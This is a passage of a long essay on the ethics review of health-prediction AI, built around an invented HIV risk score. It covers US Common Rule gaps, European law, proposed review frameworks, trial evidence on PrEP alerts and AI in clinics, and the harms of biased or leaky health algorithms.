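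The consent rules have the same imbalance. Researchers must disclose foreseeable risks "to the subject" but benefits "to the subject or to others". A consent form for the HIV study could therefore say that the score may protect other gay men without saying that it may also expose them. SACHRP objected that both harms and benefits can affect everybody, yet the regulations count only the benefits to people other than the subject. It added that AI research gains from this discrepancy because its most important harms affect groups.

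The text leaves an IRB more room than many committees use. SACHRP was describing how most IRBs would interpret the bar, and the text doesn't define "long-range". If the hospital plans to start using the score next month, harm to its patients is hardly a remote effect on public policy. An IRB can also look harder at the benefits, which the bar doesn't cover. A model that fails to identify any women produces less important knowledge than one that works for everybody, and a committee can say so without claiming power over social policy. Neither approach helps with exempt projects, which don't reach this test.

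There is a good argument for barring IRBs from considering a study's social consequences. IRBs exist to protect the people in a study. Their members are mostly not economists or experts in public policy, and no one elected them. A committee free to speculate about social consequences could also use that freedom to harm the people it was meant to help. Members who disapproved of PrEP, for example, might reject the HIV score because it could encourage casual sex. Research on needle exchange or abortion would face similar objections.

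Several speakers at the OHRP workshop had more practical worries. Eric Mah, who had run IRB offices in the University of California system, warned against "mission creep" for committees that are already overburdened and may not understand the issues. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, wanted IRBs to talk more with AI developers but thought the IRBs' authority should stay tied to risks and benefits for individuals. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind noted that IRBs review surprisingly few even of the AI projects that do involve participants.

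Resnik and colleagues report a growing view among researchers and bioethicists that the bar restricts IRBs unnecessarily, since research often has large effects on communities that committees can't ignore in good conscience. The bar is also inconsistent with the Rule's requirement that committees judge the importance of the knowledge a study will produce. If they aren't competent to predict a study's social effects, they aren't competent to make that judgment either. The objection about competence is strongest for distant and speculative harms, and much weaker for a harm such as a leaked flag, which the team can describe in advance and which would follow directly from using the model as planned. A narrower bar could let committees consider direct, foreseeable harms while still excluding speculative ones.

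### SACHRP's verdict and what happened next

SACHRP approved its recommendations on AI on 19 October 2022. It objected that the exemptions date from before very large datasets and AI were common, so much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants' rights and welfare.

SACHRP attributed much of the problem to the idea of identifiability. The exemption treats a file without names as safe, but someone can combine it with other files and work out who is in it. The 2018 Common Rule committed agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" regularly, and SACHRP called that re-examination overdue. It also suggested that if a model can infer private facts about people from patterns in data, researchers may be able to create "virtual subjects" and study them without following any of the rules, though the result is much the same as research on identifiable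 people. SACHRP asked HHS to consider whether identifiability is still a useful way to decide which research the rules cover.

SACHRP's other proposals went beyond privacy. It wanted HHS to set up ways for affected groups to discuss how research could protect their interests, and it cited the Havasupai Tribe's experience with genomic research as evidence that groups have such interests. It also wanted formal guidance so that HHS would consider expected benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. This would move the judgement from the IRB to the funder, which largely answers the objection about mandate, since a government department is supposed to make policy. SACHRP also feared that leaving each institution to fill the gap alone would make protection uneven, with some people well protected at the expense of others.

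HHS terminated SACHRP effective 31 March 2025, and its page on the committee lists no successor. The committee's recommendations remain online, but they were only advisory. The Office for Human Research Protections still exists, and its 2024 workshop covered many of the same topics but did not change what IRBs must do.

The rules may soon change, though apparently not in the direction SACHRP wanted. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision of the Common Rule among its deregulatory actions. Its examples include clearer terminology, easier handling of very small changes to a study, and wider exemptions "for certain low-risk research activities". The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) listed a rule on exemptions and IRB oversight at the proposed-rule stage in July. *Trump Plans to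 Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, reported on 20 September that HHS had not yet published the proposal. The article quotes the official notice, which describes redirecting "protective measures toward high-risk activities".

That aim is sensible, since time saved on harmless questionnaires could go to riskier studies. But IRBs already tend to treat research on records as low risk, because they mostly look at the danger to the individuals in those records. If HHS widens the exemptions without changing how committees judge risk, more projects like the HIV score will escape review.

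In June 2026, HHS also announced Operation TrialBlazer, a large programme to speed up clinical trials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes most of it as proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots. It includes future roundtables on IRB reform and an FDA plan to have a single IRB review each multi-site study. A single review would save time in a trial of the HIV score at ten hospitals, but it would not affect the earlier stages, which may get no review at all.

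### What Helsinki and European law require instead

The Declaration of Helsinki has no equivalent of the American exemption. Paragraph 32 of the 2024 version requires free and informed consent for the foreseeable secondary use of identifiable or re-identifiable data, which include many files that American researchers would treat as anonymous. Where consent is impossible or impracticable, researchers may use stored data only after a research ethics committee has approved the study. Under these rules, our hospital team would have to bring its project to a committee. The Declaration also expects researchers to assess risks to the groups involved as well as to individuals. But it is a statement of professional ethics and doesn't override US law.

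European law puts more weight on controlling data than on ethics review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless a specific ground allows it. Scientific research can be such a ground if EU or national law supports it and the researchers adopt safeguards. Replacing names with codes counts as a safeguard, but a hospital that holds the key to the codes must still comply with the GDPR. An organisation that processes health data on a large scale must also assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms beforehand. This comes closer to weighing harms than anything the American exemption requires. But the GDPR itself doesn't require approval by an ethics committee, and European countries differ on when researchers need it.

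The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, will add another check. From March 2029, when most of its rules on secondary use start to apply, researchers will apply to a public body for a permit and will normally analyse the data in a secure computing environment instead of taking a copy away. The regulation expressly allows researchers to train and test algorithms. It forbids using the data for decisions that harm a person or a group, such as refusing someone a job or charging more for insurance, and it gives patients a right to opt out. The HIV team could get a permit, but nobody could lawfully use the same data to build a tool for screening job applicants. The ban addresses this group harm directly, so an ethics committee doesn't have to predict it.

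The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Training the HIV model would therefore fall outside the Act, while a later trial or a commercial product might not. Europe does more than the United States to control who may use the records and for what, but researchers there can also finish a model before anyone has to consider whether it should be built.

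### Three ways to fill the gap

The simplest proposal is to ask researchers more questions. In *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023) wrote eight supplementary questions for IRBs at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest integrated health system. Researchers must explain, among other things, whether the training data represent the people the tool will affect, how they will protect privacy, and whether the AI informs human decisions, drives them under supervision or acts alone. If they intend to profit from veterans' data, they must say how they will give something back to them.

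During the pilot, a sponsor proposed a study of a blood test for lung cancer, with "AI" in the names of both the company and the project. The IRB used the questions to find out what the AI did and learned, after several rounds of correspondence, that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from that site, and the study later closed at another. At the Kansas City site, the IRB applied the questions to four of seven AI studies, and reviewers said they helped.

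Makridis and colleagues conclude that the questions reduce risk, but their evidence is a handful of studies and some favourable comments, with no comparison group. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, object that the pilot did not show any change in review outcomes or in the protection of participants. They add that reviewers get no guidance on what counts as a good enough answer about transparency, and no help in deciding whether a project is exempt. The questions about risk also concentrate on study participants. They would help a committee notice that the HIV model was trained on data from too few women, but the committee would still be barred from considering what happens to people the model later flags.

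Eto and colleagues propose matching the review to the project's stage. Before development starts, researchers state what the system is for, whom it is meant to serve, where it will run and which decisions it may not make. For the HIV score, they could include a rule that no employer or insurer may ever see a flag. In the first stage, the model learns from old data, and the IRB examines data quality, scientific design and consent. It also stops researchers from claiming that a model will help patients when it has only found patterns in old records. In the second stage, the team tests the model's outputs without letting them affect anyone's care, and the IRB looks for errors that fall on particular groups. In the third stage, the outputs influence real decisions, so the IRB requires a way for people to override them, defined results that would stop the study, and plans for monitoring and for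 switching the system off.

These stages fit the HIV project well, especially the required stopping points, which would help if a trial began to do harm. Eto and colleagues, who designed the framework, report presenting it at more than 28 institutions and conferences, and count at least 21 institutions that have adopted or adapted it. As evidence that it works, they offer grateful comments from users, the same kind of evidence they criticise in the Veterans Affairs pilot, and nobody has yet shown that it makes participants safer.

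The framework's harder problem is legal. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, call retrospective access to de-identified data the most common ethical route for first-stage AI studies. An IRB has no federal duty to review most of that work, so the framework's first-stage checks depend on hospitals choosing to require them. Once the tool enters routine use, responsibility passes from the IRB to the institution, so the framework improves review in the middle of a project, where the Common Rule was already strongest.

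Stanford University ties ethics review to funding instead. Under its Ethics and Society Review, researchers who apply to participating grant programmes must describe the risks their work poses to society and to groups within it, and commit to ways of reducing those risks. A panel of faculty from different disciplines discusses the statement with them, and the university releases funds only after the process is complete. Because the review is separate from the IRB, neither the exemption nor the bar on considering long-range effects limits it. A panel could ask the HIV team about the 1,900 false alarms before the team opened any records.

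Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who designed the process, evaluated its first year with a large AI grant programme at Stanford. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be between 37% and 77%. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the involvement of diverse stakeholders, misuse of the research and the representation of different people in datasets, all of which bear on an HIV score.

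This evidence is better than that for either of the other proposals, because changing a project's design is at least a step towards preventing harm. But it consists of what researchers said about a process that controlled their funding, and the evaluation did not follow the projects to see whether anyone was better off. Eto and colleagues also doubt that institutions with less money and staff could run such a review quickly. The review also reaches only people who need a grant from a participating programme. A hospital data team on ordinary salaries, working with records the hospital already holds, could build the same HIV score without review by the panel or an IRB.

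## What benefits can be counted before anyone has been helped?

When a committee does review an HIV score, the researchers have to name a benefit, and they usually name the infections that doctors could prevent with it. But when the committee meets, the model isn't finished, perhaps no clinic has agreed to use it, and nobody knows whether the patients it flags will want PrEP. The people whose records are used, however, are at risk as soon as the researchers open the file.

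### Direct, collateral and aspirational benefits

The bioethicist Nancy King sorted the benefits of research by who gets them and how. *More than one and less than many*, an article on gene-therapy trials in children, quotes her definitions. A direct benefit comes from receiving the intervention under study, as when a new drug cures a participant. A collateral benefit comes from being in the study, even without the intervention, such as a free check-up or a payment. An aspirational benefit is a benefit to society, including future patients. Under American law on research with children, the prospect of direct benefit affects how much risk researchers may impose, what consent they need and who must review the study.

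King would leave collateral benefits out of the weighing. *Placebo in Surgical Research* reports her two reasons: better care inside studies might weaken the pressure to improve ordinary care, and researchers could use these benefits, which they control, to manipulate vulnerable patients into joining. The article supports her view but says participants should still receive any collateral benefits a study produces. This seems right for an HIV trial. A free HIV test is worth a lot to someone who has no doctor, but a team with an insecure database should fix it rather than add free tests until the benefits appear to outweigh the harms.

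Training a model on old records usually offers only aspirational benefits, those to future patients. The team gives nobody PrEP and never meets the patients whose records it uses, so those patients don't get a check-up or a payment. The study might help one of them only if a researcher notices a positive HIV test that no one followed up, because a call to that patient could save his life. But if the team works with a file without names, which privacy rules encourage to protect patients from a leak, it can't make the call.

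Aspirational benefit is legitimate, and a great deal of medical research depends on it. It is also very easy to overstate, because the people who are supposed to benefit aren't there to report whether they did.

### From a flag to a prevented infection

An HIV score prevents an infection only if several steps all succeed. After the model flags the right person, a clinician has to raise the subject, the clinic has to offer PrEP at a price the patient can pay, and the patient has to accept it and keep taking it. The expected benefit is a product:

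infections prevented = future infections × share flagged × share whose clinician acts × share offered PrEP × share who accept × share who keep taking it × effectiveness of PrEP

Each share is a share of the people who completed the previous step. The table uses the earlier invented population, in which 200 patients will catch HIV. The figures are based on the assumptions that clinics can offer PrEP to 80% of the patients whose doctors raise it, that half of those patients accept, that half of those who accept keep taking it, and that PrEP always works for them, which is nearly true.

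| Invented example | Future cases flagged | Doctor acts | PrEP offered | PrEP accepted | Kept up, infection prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds 50%, doctors act on 50% of flags | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Model finds 80%, doctors act on 50% | 160 | 80 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| Model finds 50%, doctors act on 90% | 100 | 90 | 72 | 36 | 18 |
| Model finds everyone, doctors act on 5% | 200 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

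In the top row, 190 of the 200 infections still happen, even though no single step looks disastrous. Finding 80% of cases prevents six more infections, but in the earlier example this meant flagging 8,000 people instead of 2,000. Persuading doctors to act on more of the existing flags prevents eight more without labelling anyone new. If doctors ignore nearly every flag, even a perfect model will prevent almost no infections.

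Two corrections usually shrink the estimate further. The first is for patients who would have got PrEP anyway. According to bioethics slides for committees from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the regulations count only benefits that may result from the research, not those of therapies people would receive without it. If ordinary care would have prevented four of the ten infections in the top row, only six can be credited to the score. The second correction is for which patients drop out. A man who hides his sex life from his doctor may be at high risk and also unlikely to accept PrEP when she brings it up. If the team uses the acceptance rate among all flagged patients, it will overestimate the benefit for people like him.

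Some of these losses are large in practice. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* followed people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, whom health teams tried to enrol in extra support. Of 9,266 eligible patients, the teams engaged 2,845, or 31%, even though a single recorded encounter counted as engagement. Suicide-prevention programmes depend on a similar chain of steps, and the help they lead to is less certain to work than PrEP.

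A team can investigate the later steps before finishing its model by asking the clinics how many patients now accept PrEP when a doctor offers it, and how many are still taking it six months later. Answering these questions doesn't require linking 100,000 people's records.

### What doctors did with HIV flags

Volk, Leyden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Electronic Health Records to Improve HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis Care*, tested the middle of this chain at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. They used a model to estimate each patient's chance of catching HIV within three years. They randomly assigned 121 primary care clinicians in San Francisco either to usual care or to receive a prompt to discuss HIV prevention and PrEP before a visit from any patient whose estimated risk was above a set threshold. They then checked whether PrEP care began within 90 days, counting a discussion,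 a referral or a filled prescription.

The clinicians had 5,051 appointments with eligible patients, 2,471 in the message group and 2,580 in the usual-care group. PrEP care began in 6.0% of cases in the message group and 4.5% in the usual-care group. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups started care, was 1.32, where 1 would mean no difference. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 2.1, which is consistent with anything from a modest reduction to a doubling. Even if the 1.5-point difference is real, it means one extra start per roughly 67 appointments. Some of the starts counted were only conversations, and the main outcome did not include infections.

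The average combined two very different results. The hazard ratio was 2.59 (1.30 to 5.16) among clinicians who also treated people with HIV and 0.89 (0.59 to 1.35) among the rest, and a statistical test indicated that the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. However, according to Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Decision support trial reflects challenges of expanding HIV prevention*, only 12 of the doctors treated people with HIV, six in each arm. A couple of unusually keen doctors could have produced much of the higher ratio.

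Still, the pattern is plausible. The message did not give the patient's level of risk or the data behind it. Jonathan Volk, who led the trial, suggested that doctors without HIV patients might need to know more about why a particular person was at risk, and might be less comfortable talking about sex, especially with gay men. Michael Silverberg, the senior researcher, pointed to competing demands in short visits. The model had passed earlier tests of accuracy, and doctors could refer patients to a dedicated team, so they did not have to build a PrEP service from scratch. For most of the doctors, the intervention seems to have failed between reading the message and starting an awkward conversation, and their patients may well have been the ones who most needed a prompt.

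*Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis* describes Parkland Health, a county-funded system in Dallas that serves many uninsured people. From July 2020, primary care clinicians received an alert about PrEP when a patient had recently tested positive for chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis. In April 2022, Parkland added a machine-learning model, and clinicians also began receiving the alert for anyone the model rated as high risk. The researchers compared the 21 months before the change with the three months after it.

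| Parkland Health | Alert based on recent infection | Alert with HIV model added |
|---|---|---|
| Months in use | 21 | 3 |
| Patients flagged | 678 | 1,666 |
| PrEP prescriptions within 90 days | 31 | 11 |
| Prescriptions per month | 1.48 | 3.67 |
| Patients flagged per prescription | 22 | 151 |
| Patients counselled about PrEP | 116 (17%) | 44 (3%) |

The researchers stress that monthly prescriptions rose about two and a half times, but the number of people flagged as possible candidates for each prescription rose about sevenfold. Weighing benefits against harms requires both numbers. The absolute gain was also small. Clinicians wrote two prescriptions for 98 flagged patients in the three months just before the change, and eleven prescriptions in the three months after it.

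It is also unclear whether the model was finding people at risk of HIV. The median age of flagged patients rose from 36 to 52, although 57% of people newly diagnosed in Dallas County in 2020 were between 25 and 44. The researchers think the model identified people whom doctors usually overlook, but it might equally have flagged people who were never going to catch HIV. Two patients flagged under the old rule were later diagnosed with HIV and none flagged under the new one were, but these numbers are far too small to settle the question.

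The results for HIV testing are more encouraging. Clinicians ordered about one test for every three flagged patients under either alert, and since the new alert flagged many more people, monthly HIV tests rose from 10 to 182. A test can find an infection that someone doesn't know about, and treatment can then begin. But this was a before-and-after study during the pandemic, and Parkland trained its clinicians in sexual health at the same time, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the model. Two of the researchers also had research funding from Gilead Sciences, which makes PrEP drugs.

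Better evidence should come from community health centres, which treat many of the poorest patients in the United States. In *Implementing an Automated Prediction Model to Improve Prescribing of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis*, Krakower, Lieberman and colleagues (2023) describe a pilot at three of these centres that sent clinicians alerts for 2.2% of 33,803 patients. Only about 30 people, or 0.09% of all patients, received new PrEP prescriptions, though this was 4.5 times the rate at matched clinics (0.02%). In interviews, clinicians said the tool helped them discuss PrEP with patients who would not have raised it themselves because of stigma.

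The full trial is under way in 16 centres, from Oakland to Atlanta. Harvard Pilgrim Health Care's *Predictive Analytics and Clinical Decision Support to Improve PrEP Prescribing* describes a stepped-wedge design, in which clinics switch from usual care to the new tool at different times. The researchers want to know whether patients start PrEP and stay on it, which covers a step the Kaiser trial left out. Clinicians also get coaching on PrEP, which is sensible given what happened in San Francisco but will make it harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from the model. The trial began in April 2025, and Harvard Pilgrim expects to complete it in July 2030. Until then, anyone who proposes an HIV score for clinics like these is guessing at most of the numbers in the chain.

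Contacting patients directly avoids relying on a reluctant doctor, but patients may not act on the message. *An electronic health record-based strategy to increase PrEP decision-making among cisgender women* (2025) describes a Chicago pilot that used a simple search of medical records, with no machine learning, to find women who might benefit from PrEP. Researchers sent 50 of them a leaflet, a two-minute video and an offer of a quick appointment with a doctor experienced in PrEP. Of these women, 64% opened the leaflet, 8% watched the video and none booked an appointment. In a companion study, women whom staff showed the same materials scored 9.4 out of 10 on a quiz about PrEP, against 5.8 for women who had not seen them, so the materials informed the women who looked at them. With only 50 women, the pilot can't rule out a small effect on PrEP use.

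### Trials of AI with underserved patients

Few trials of AI in health care follow patients long enough to see whether they get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did. It took place in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi that serve people of all incomes, including many from informal settlements (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. It read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

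Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers with the assistant also wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But patients did about equally well in both groups. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

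After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. One reason for the disappointing outcome may be that officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the red-alert cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewing doctors considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases, a problem that a better language model would not fix by itself.

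*Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports a better result from mMitra, a programme in India that sends automated voice messages to expectant and new mothers from underserved communities in Mumbai and nearby districts. Many mothers in such programmes stop listening, and ARMMAN, the charity that runs mMitra, can't follow up with everybody. Researchers therefore used a model to choose whom to contact, and ran a randomised trial with over 34,000 mothers. The AI-targeted outreach improved the mothers' health behaviour as well as their listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of the five-year project, reaches the same conclusion.

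The project's method, restless multi-armed bandits, divides scarce help among people whose circumstances keep changing. It tries to estimate how much difference help would make to each person, whereas an HIV score estimates only the person's risk. A woman at very high risk may already be on PrEP, so offering it to her would make little difference. The Indian trial also had a service in place before the model was introduced. The trial measured only behaviour and did not show that fewer mothers or babies fell ill, although ARMMAN had earlier found that regular listening improved their health.

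Diabetes can damage the retina, but patients referred to a specialist after eye screening often never go. AI can help by giving results faster. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomised 275 patients who needed a referral. Of those who got the AI's result immediately, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral with AI, though results varied widely between studies. The paper attributes the increase to redesigned services as well as the software. This evidence shows that AI can help poor patients reach a specialist, but not yet that it has saved anyone's sight.

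### When the prediction itself is poor

All of these projects began with a model or a rule that picked out people reasonably well. A team that has only a proposal can't assume it will have one. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 facts about American teenagers and their families, from household income to whether a school had suspended the child. They used a long-running survey of children born in large US cities around 2000, which oversampled families with unmarried parents. The team used information collected between birth and age nine to predict outcomes at age fifteen, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

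They scored the models with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors ÷ squared errors from guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of them the chosen model did no better than the average. The team also compared each chosen model with a regression that used a single fact about the family, and the median gain over that regression was 0.01. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, but the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted it about as well as the full procedure did.

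This doesn't mean that an HIV score would fail. The survey team used standard methods and data on 2,121 families to predict outcomes six years ahead, and they note that larger datasets, shorter periods or newer methods might do better. R² can also be very low for a rare event even when a model is useful. The invented HIV model, at its high cut-off, would have an R² of only about 0.02, though the people it flags have 25 times the average risk. The comparison with a simple rule applies much better to HIV prediction. At Parkland, flagging patients with a recent sexually transmitted infection led to far more prescriptions per flagged patient than the model did. A team that wants to expose thousands of records to build a complex model should first test how well one or two facts would do.

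Cantrell and colleagues also had to judge benefit before they knew their results. For each outcome, they asked whether they could foresee someone using such predictions to help many people, and whether someone could use them to harm many people. They predicted harmless outcomes without debate. If an outcome could be both helpful and harmful, they discussed it as a team and, by default, predicted it. If it was harmful and had no foreseeable use, they left it out by default. They dropped two questions on whether the teenager had ever liked a girl, or a boy, as more than a friend, because these came close to sexual orientation. This filter is sensible but easy to pass, because a benefit only has to be foreseeable, not likely. An HIV score would count as helpful even if no clinic planned to use it.

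### Does research need a programme waiting for it?

One response is to allow predictive research on vulnerable people's records only when it is tied to a programme that can use the result, as an HIV working group has urged. If no clinic will act on the flags, the share of patients whose clinician acts is zero, so the multiplication gives zero infections prevented, however good the model is. The patients in the file would risk having their data exposed for the sake of a publication. Fieggen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *The role of machine learning in HIV risk prediction*, expect machine learning to help end the HIV epidemic by directing tests and PrEP to the people most at risk, but they concede part of this point by listing integration into routine prevention services among the main barriers to tangible impact.

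Nobody can plan a programme around a model before knowing whether prediction works at all, and exploratory research is how people find out. A negative result can also be useful. After reading Cantrell and colleagues' results, a government that was about to score families for social services could drop the plan, saving money and sparing people false labels. A count of people helped by the models would not include that benefit. The Kaiser trial's unclear overall result was also valuable, because it gave other health systems reason to think that a single message to a busy doctor may not be enough.

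Both sides are partly right, and which has the stronger case depends largely on the amount of risk. The families in the survey had agreed to take part in research, and the team needed no new data from them. It is harder to justify linking the named records of HIV patients who were never asked, just to see what a model can find. A null result is more useful to a health ministry when the trial was large enough to rule out a major benefit, as the Kenyan one was. A small study that finds nothing may have missed a real effect, and when a null result goes unpublished, the next team puts another set of patients at risk to get the same answer.

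Requiring a working programme in advance would therefore block some research that could prevent harm. A fairer condition would be that some identifiable decision depends on the result. For example, a hospital choosing between an HIV score and an evening PrEP clinic could decide beforehand how accurate the score would have to be, and how many doctors would have to act on it, to justify giving up the clinic.

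## How can a health algorithm put lives at risk?

An HIV risk score prevents an infection only if a doctor acts on it and the patient takes PrEP, but it can harm people even if neither happens. A model may underestimate how ill someone is, so that help goes to others. The data, or a label the model produced, may reach the police or a violent relative. A government may search health records for people it wants to deport, and patients who fear this may stop seeing a doctor. Researchers have measured errors in models fairly well. For the other dangers, there are good records of what happened to the data but much poorer records of how people were affected.

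### When cost stands in for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of these algorithms using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider whether their patients above the 55th percentile would benefit.

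At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the algorithm predicted each patient's cost, which seems a sensible proxy for illness. Black patients in the study had 58% more active illnesses than white patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but they cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white one. An algorithm can predict cost equally well for both groups and still rank Black patients too low, so a developer who checked only how accurately it predicted cost would find nothing wrong.

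Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. The study measured illness and selection for the programme, not deaths. Some of the people the algorithm passed over may well have died sooner for lack of help, but nobody can work out how many from a gap in chronic illnesses.

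Whether the error made anyone worse off also depends on what the programme is compared with. Sick Black patients did worse than they would have if the hospital had chosen people by illness. They may have been no worse off than with no programme, unless their doctors took a low score as reassurance and paid them less attention. The same could happen with an HIV score.

Checking for this mistake has since become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which compares outcomes an algorithm could be trained to predict, such as total costs or the number of chronic conditions. It needed only 1,024 patients' records, 3% of those available, to identify the outcome least biased between Black and white patients. But developers don't always check for bias. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review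 of 84 studies of decision-support tools for surgery, of which only five reported any analysis of equity.

Errors are more likely to endanger life in sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. When researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis. Those figures imply that about 70 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and that the model caught about 23 of these, missed 47 and raised nearly 160 false alarms. Doctors also watch for sepsis themselves, so they may still catch cases the model misses. But a tired doctor who relies on the model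 may start treatment later if it gives no alert, and frequent false alarms may lead doctors to ignore real ones.

The closest evidence of deaths comes from tools that don't use machine learning. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, are less accurate for some racial groups, and *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* links the low oxygen levels they miss to higher mortality. It also describes kidney formulas whose correction for race overestimated Black patients' kidney function, which contributed to delays in their access to transplant waiting lists. A machine-learning model trained on data from these tools would learn the same errors.

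### Labels that no record contained

A model can infer a patient's sexuality even if the hospital has never asked about it, creating sensitive information that could leak. In *Recommendations on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data & Analytics* (2024), the Working Group on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data and Analytics considered a project to predict which HIV patients will stop taking their medicine. Researchers would run language software over doctors' notes, which contain scattered remarks about things like a new boyfriend or drug use. The software would look for features that the researchers had chosen and add a tag to the patient's record for each one it found. The Working Group's examples of tags include injecting drugs, sex between men and selling sex.

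The remarks were already in the notes, but someone who wanted to find every drug user would have had to read thousands of pages, whereas with the tags they can sort a spreadsheet. A tag may also be wrong, for instance if the software marks a patient as injecting drugs when the note says they have stopped, and a police officer who sees only the tag couldn't know this.

The model then adds a new sensitive fact about each person, their risk score. In another of the Working Group's scenarios, a phone company calculates an HIV risk score for every SIM card in the country from the timing, location and recipients of calls and texts. Many of the phones' owners would never have visited an HIV clinic or agreed to anything. Adding more data sources makes such files more revealing, sometimes for little gain. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* describes a model of overdose risk for 237,259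 people on Medicaid, in which human services and criminal justice records improved the predictions only modestly.

Removing names protects people less than one might expect, especially in data on where they go. Suppose a city has a million phones, and about one in 100 is in any given district at a time. Someone who knows that a man was in one district on Monday morning can narrow the list to about 10,000 phones. A second sighting, at another time and place, leaves about 100, and a third leaves about one. The sightings could come from dated photographs or a colleague's memory. Some sightings narrow the list very little, because real movements are less random than this and neighbours often travel to the same places. But the Working Group cites a study in which four data points were sometimes enough to identify a person in an anonymised dataset. Anyone who identifies the man's phone can also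 see all the data linked to it, including the HIV score.

Private health information can often be revealed without anyone trying to uncover it. In India, health programmes can take women's phone numbers from public registers of mothers and children and enrol the women in messaging campaigns without asking them. Tiffin, George and LeFevre (2019), in *How to use relevant data for maximal benefit with minimal risk*, warn that a message about family planning can cause conflict when it arrives on a phone the family shares. A message about PrEP could cause the same conflict or more serious harm.

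Police can also ask for the data. Members of the Working Group described cases in which charities had collected data to find sex workers who needed HIV prevention, and police departments sought the data to arrest those sex workers. The Working Group gives no country or date and doesn't say whether the police succeeded. This testimony is weaker evidence than a documented arrest, but it does show that the danger isn't just hypothetical.

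The people running a project in Malawi found that anonymised phone records could reveal mass gatherings where Covid-19 might spread. The country was holding a bitterly contested election that year, and the same method could have shown the government where its opponents were meeting. A map of crowds would have been enough for this, even if no phone owner was identified. The team dropped the project because they judged that the risks far outweighed the benefits. Their decision may have allowed infections that the maps would have prevented, but nobody can now measure how many.

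Exposing people as queer can lead to their deaths. Tomasev and colleagues cite coordinated campaigns to out queer people, some of which ended in suicide, and note that authorities in countries that punish homosexuality already use dating apps to locate or entrap people. They don't trace these cases to health data or to a risk score. But a file of HIV data could supply the same information about far more people at once.

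### From Medicaid to immigration enforcement

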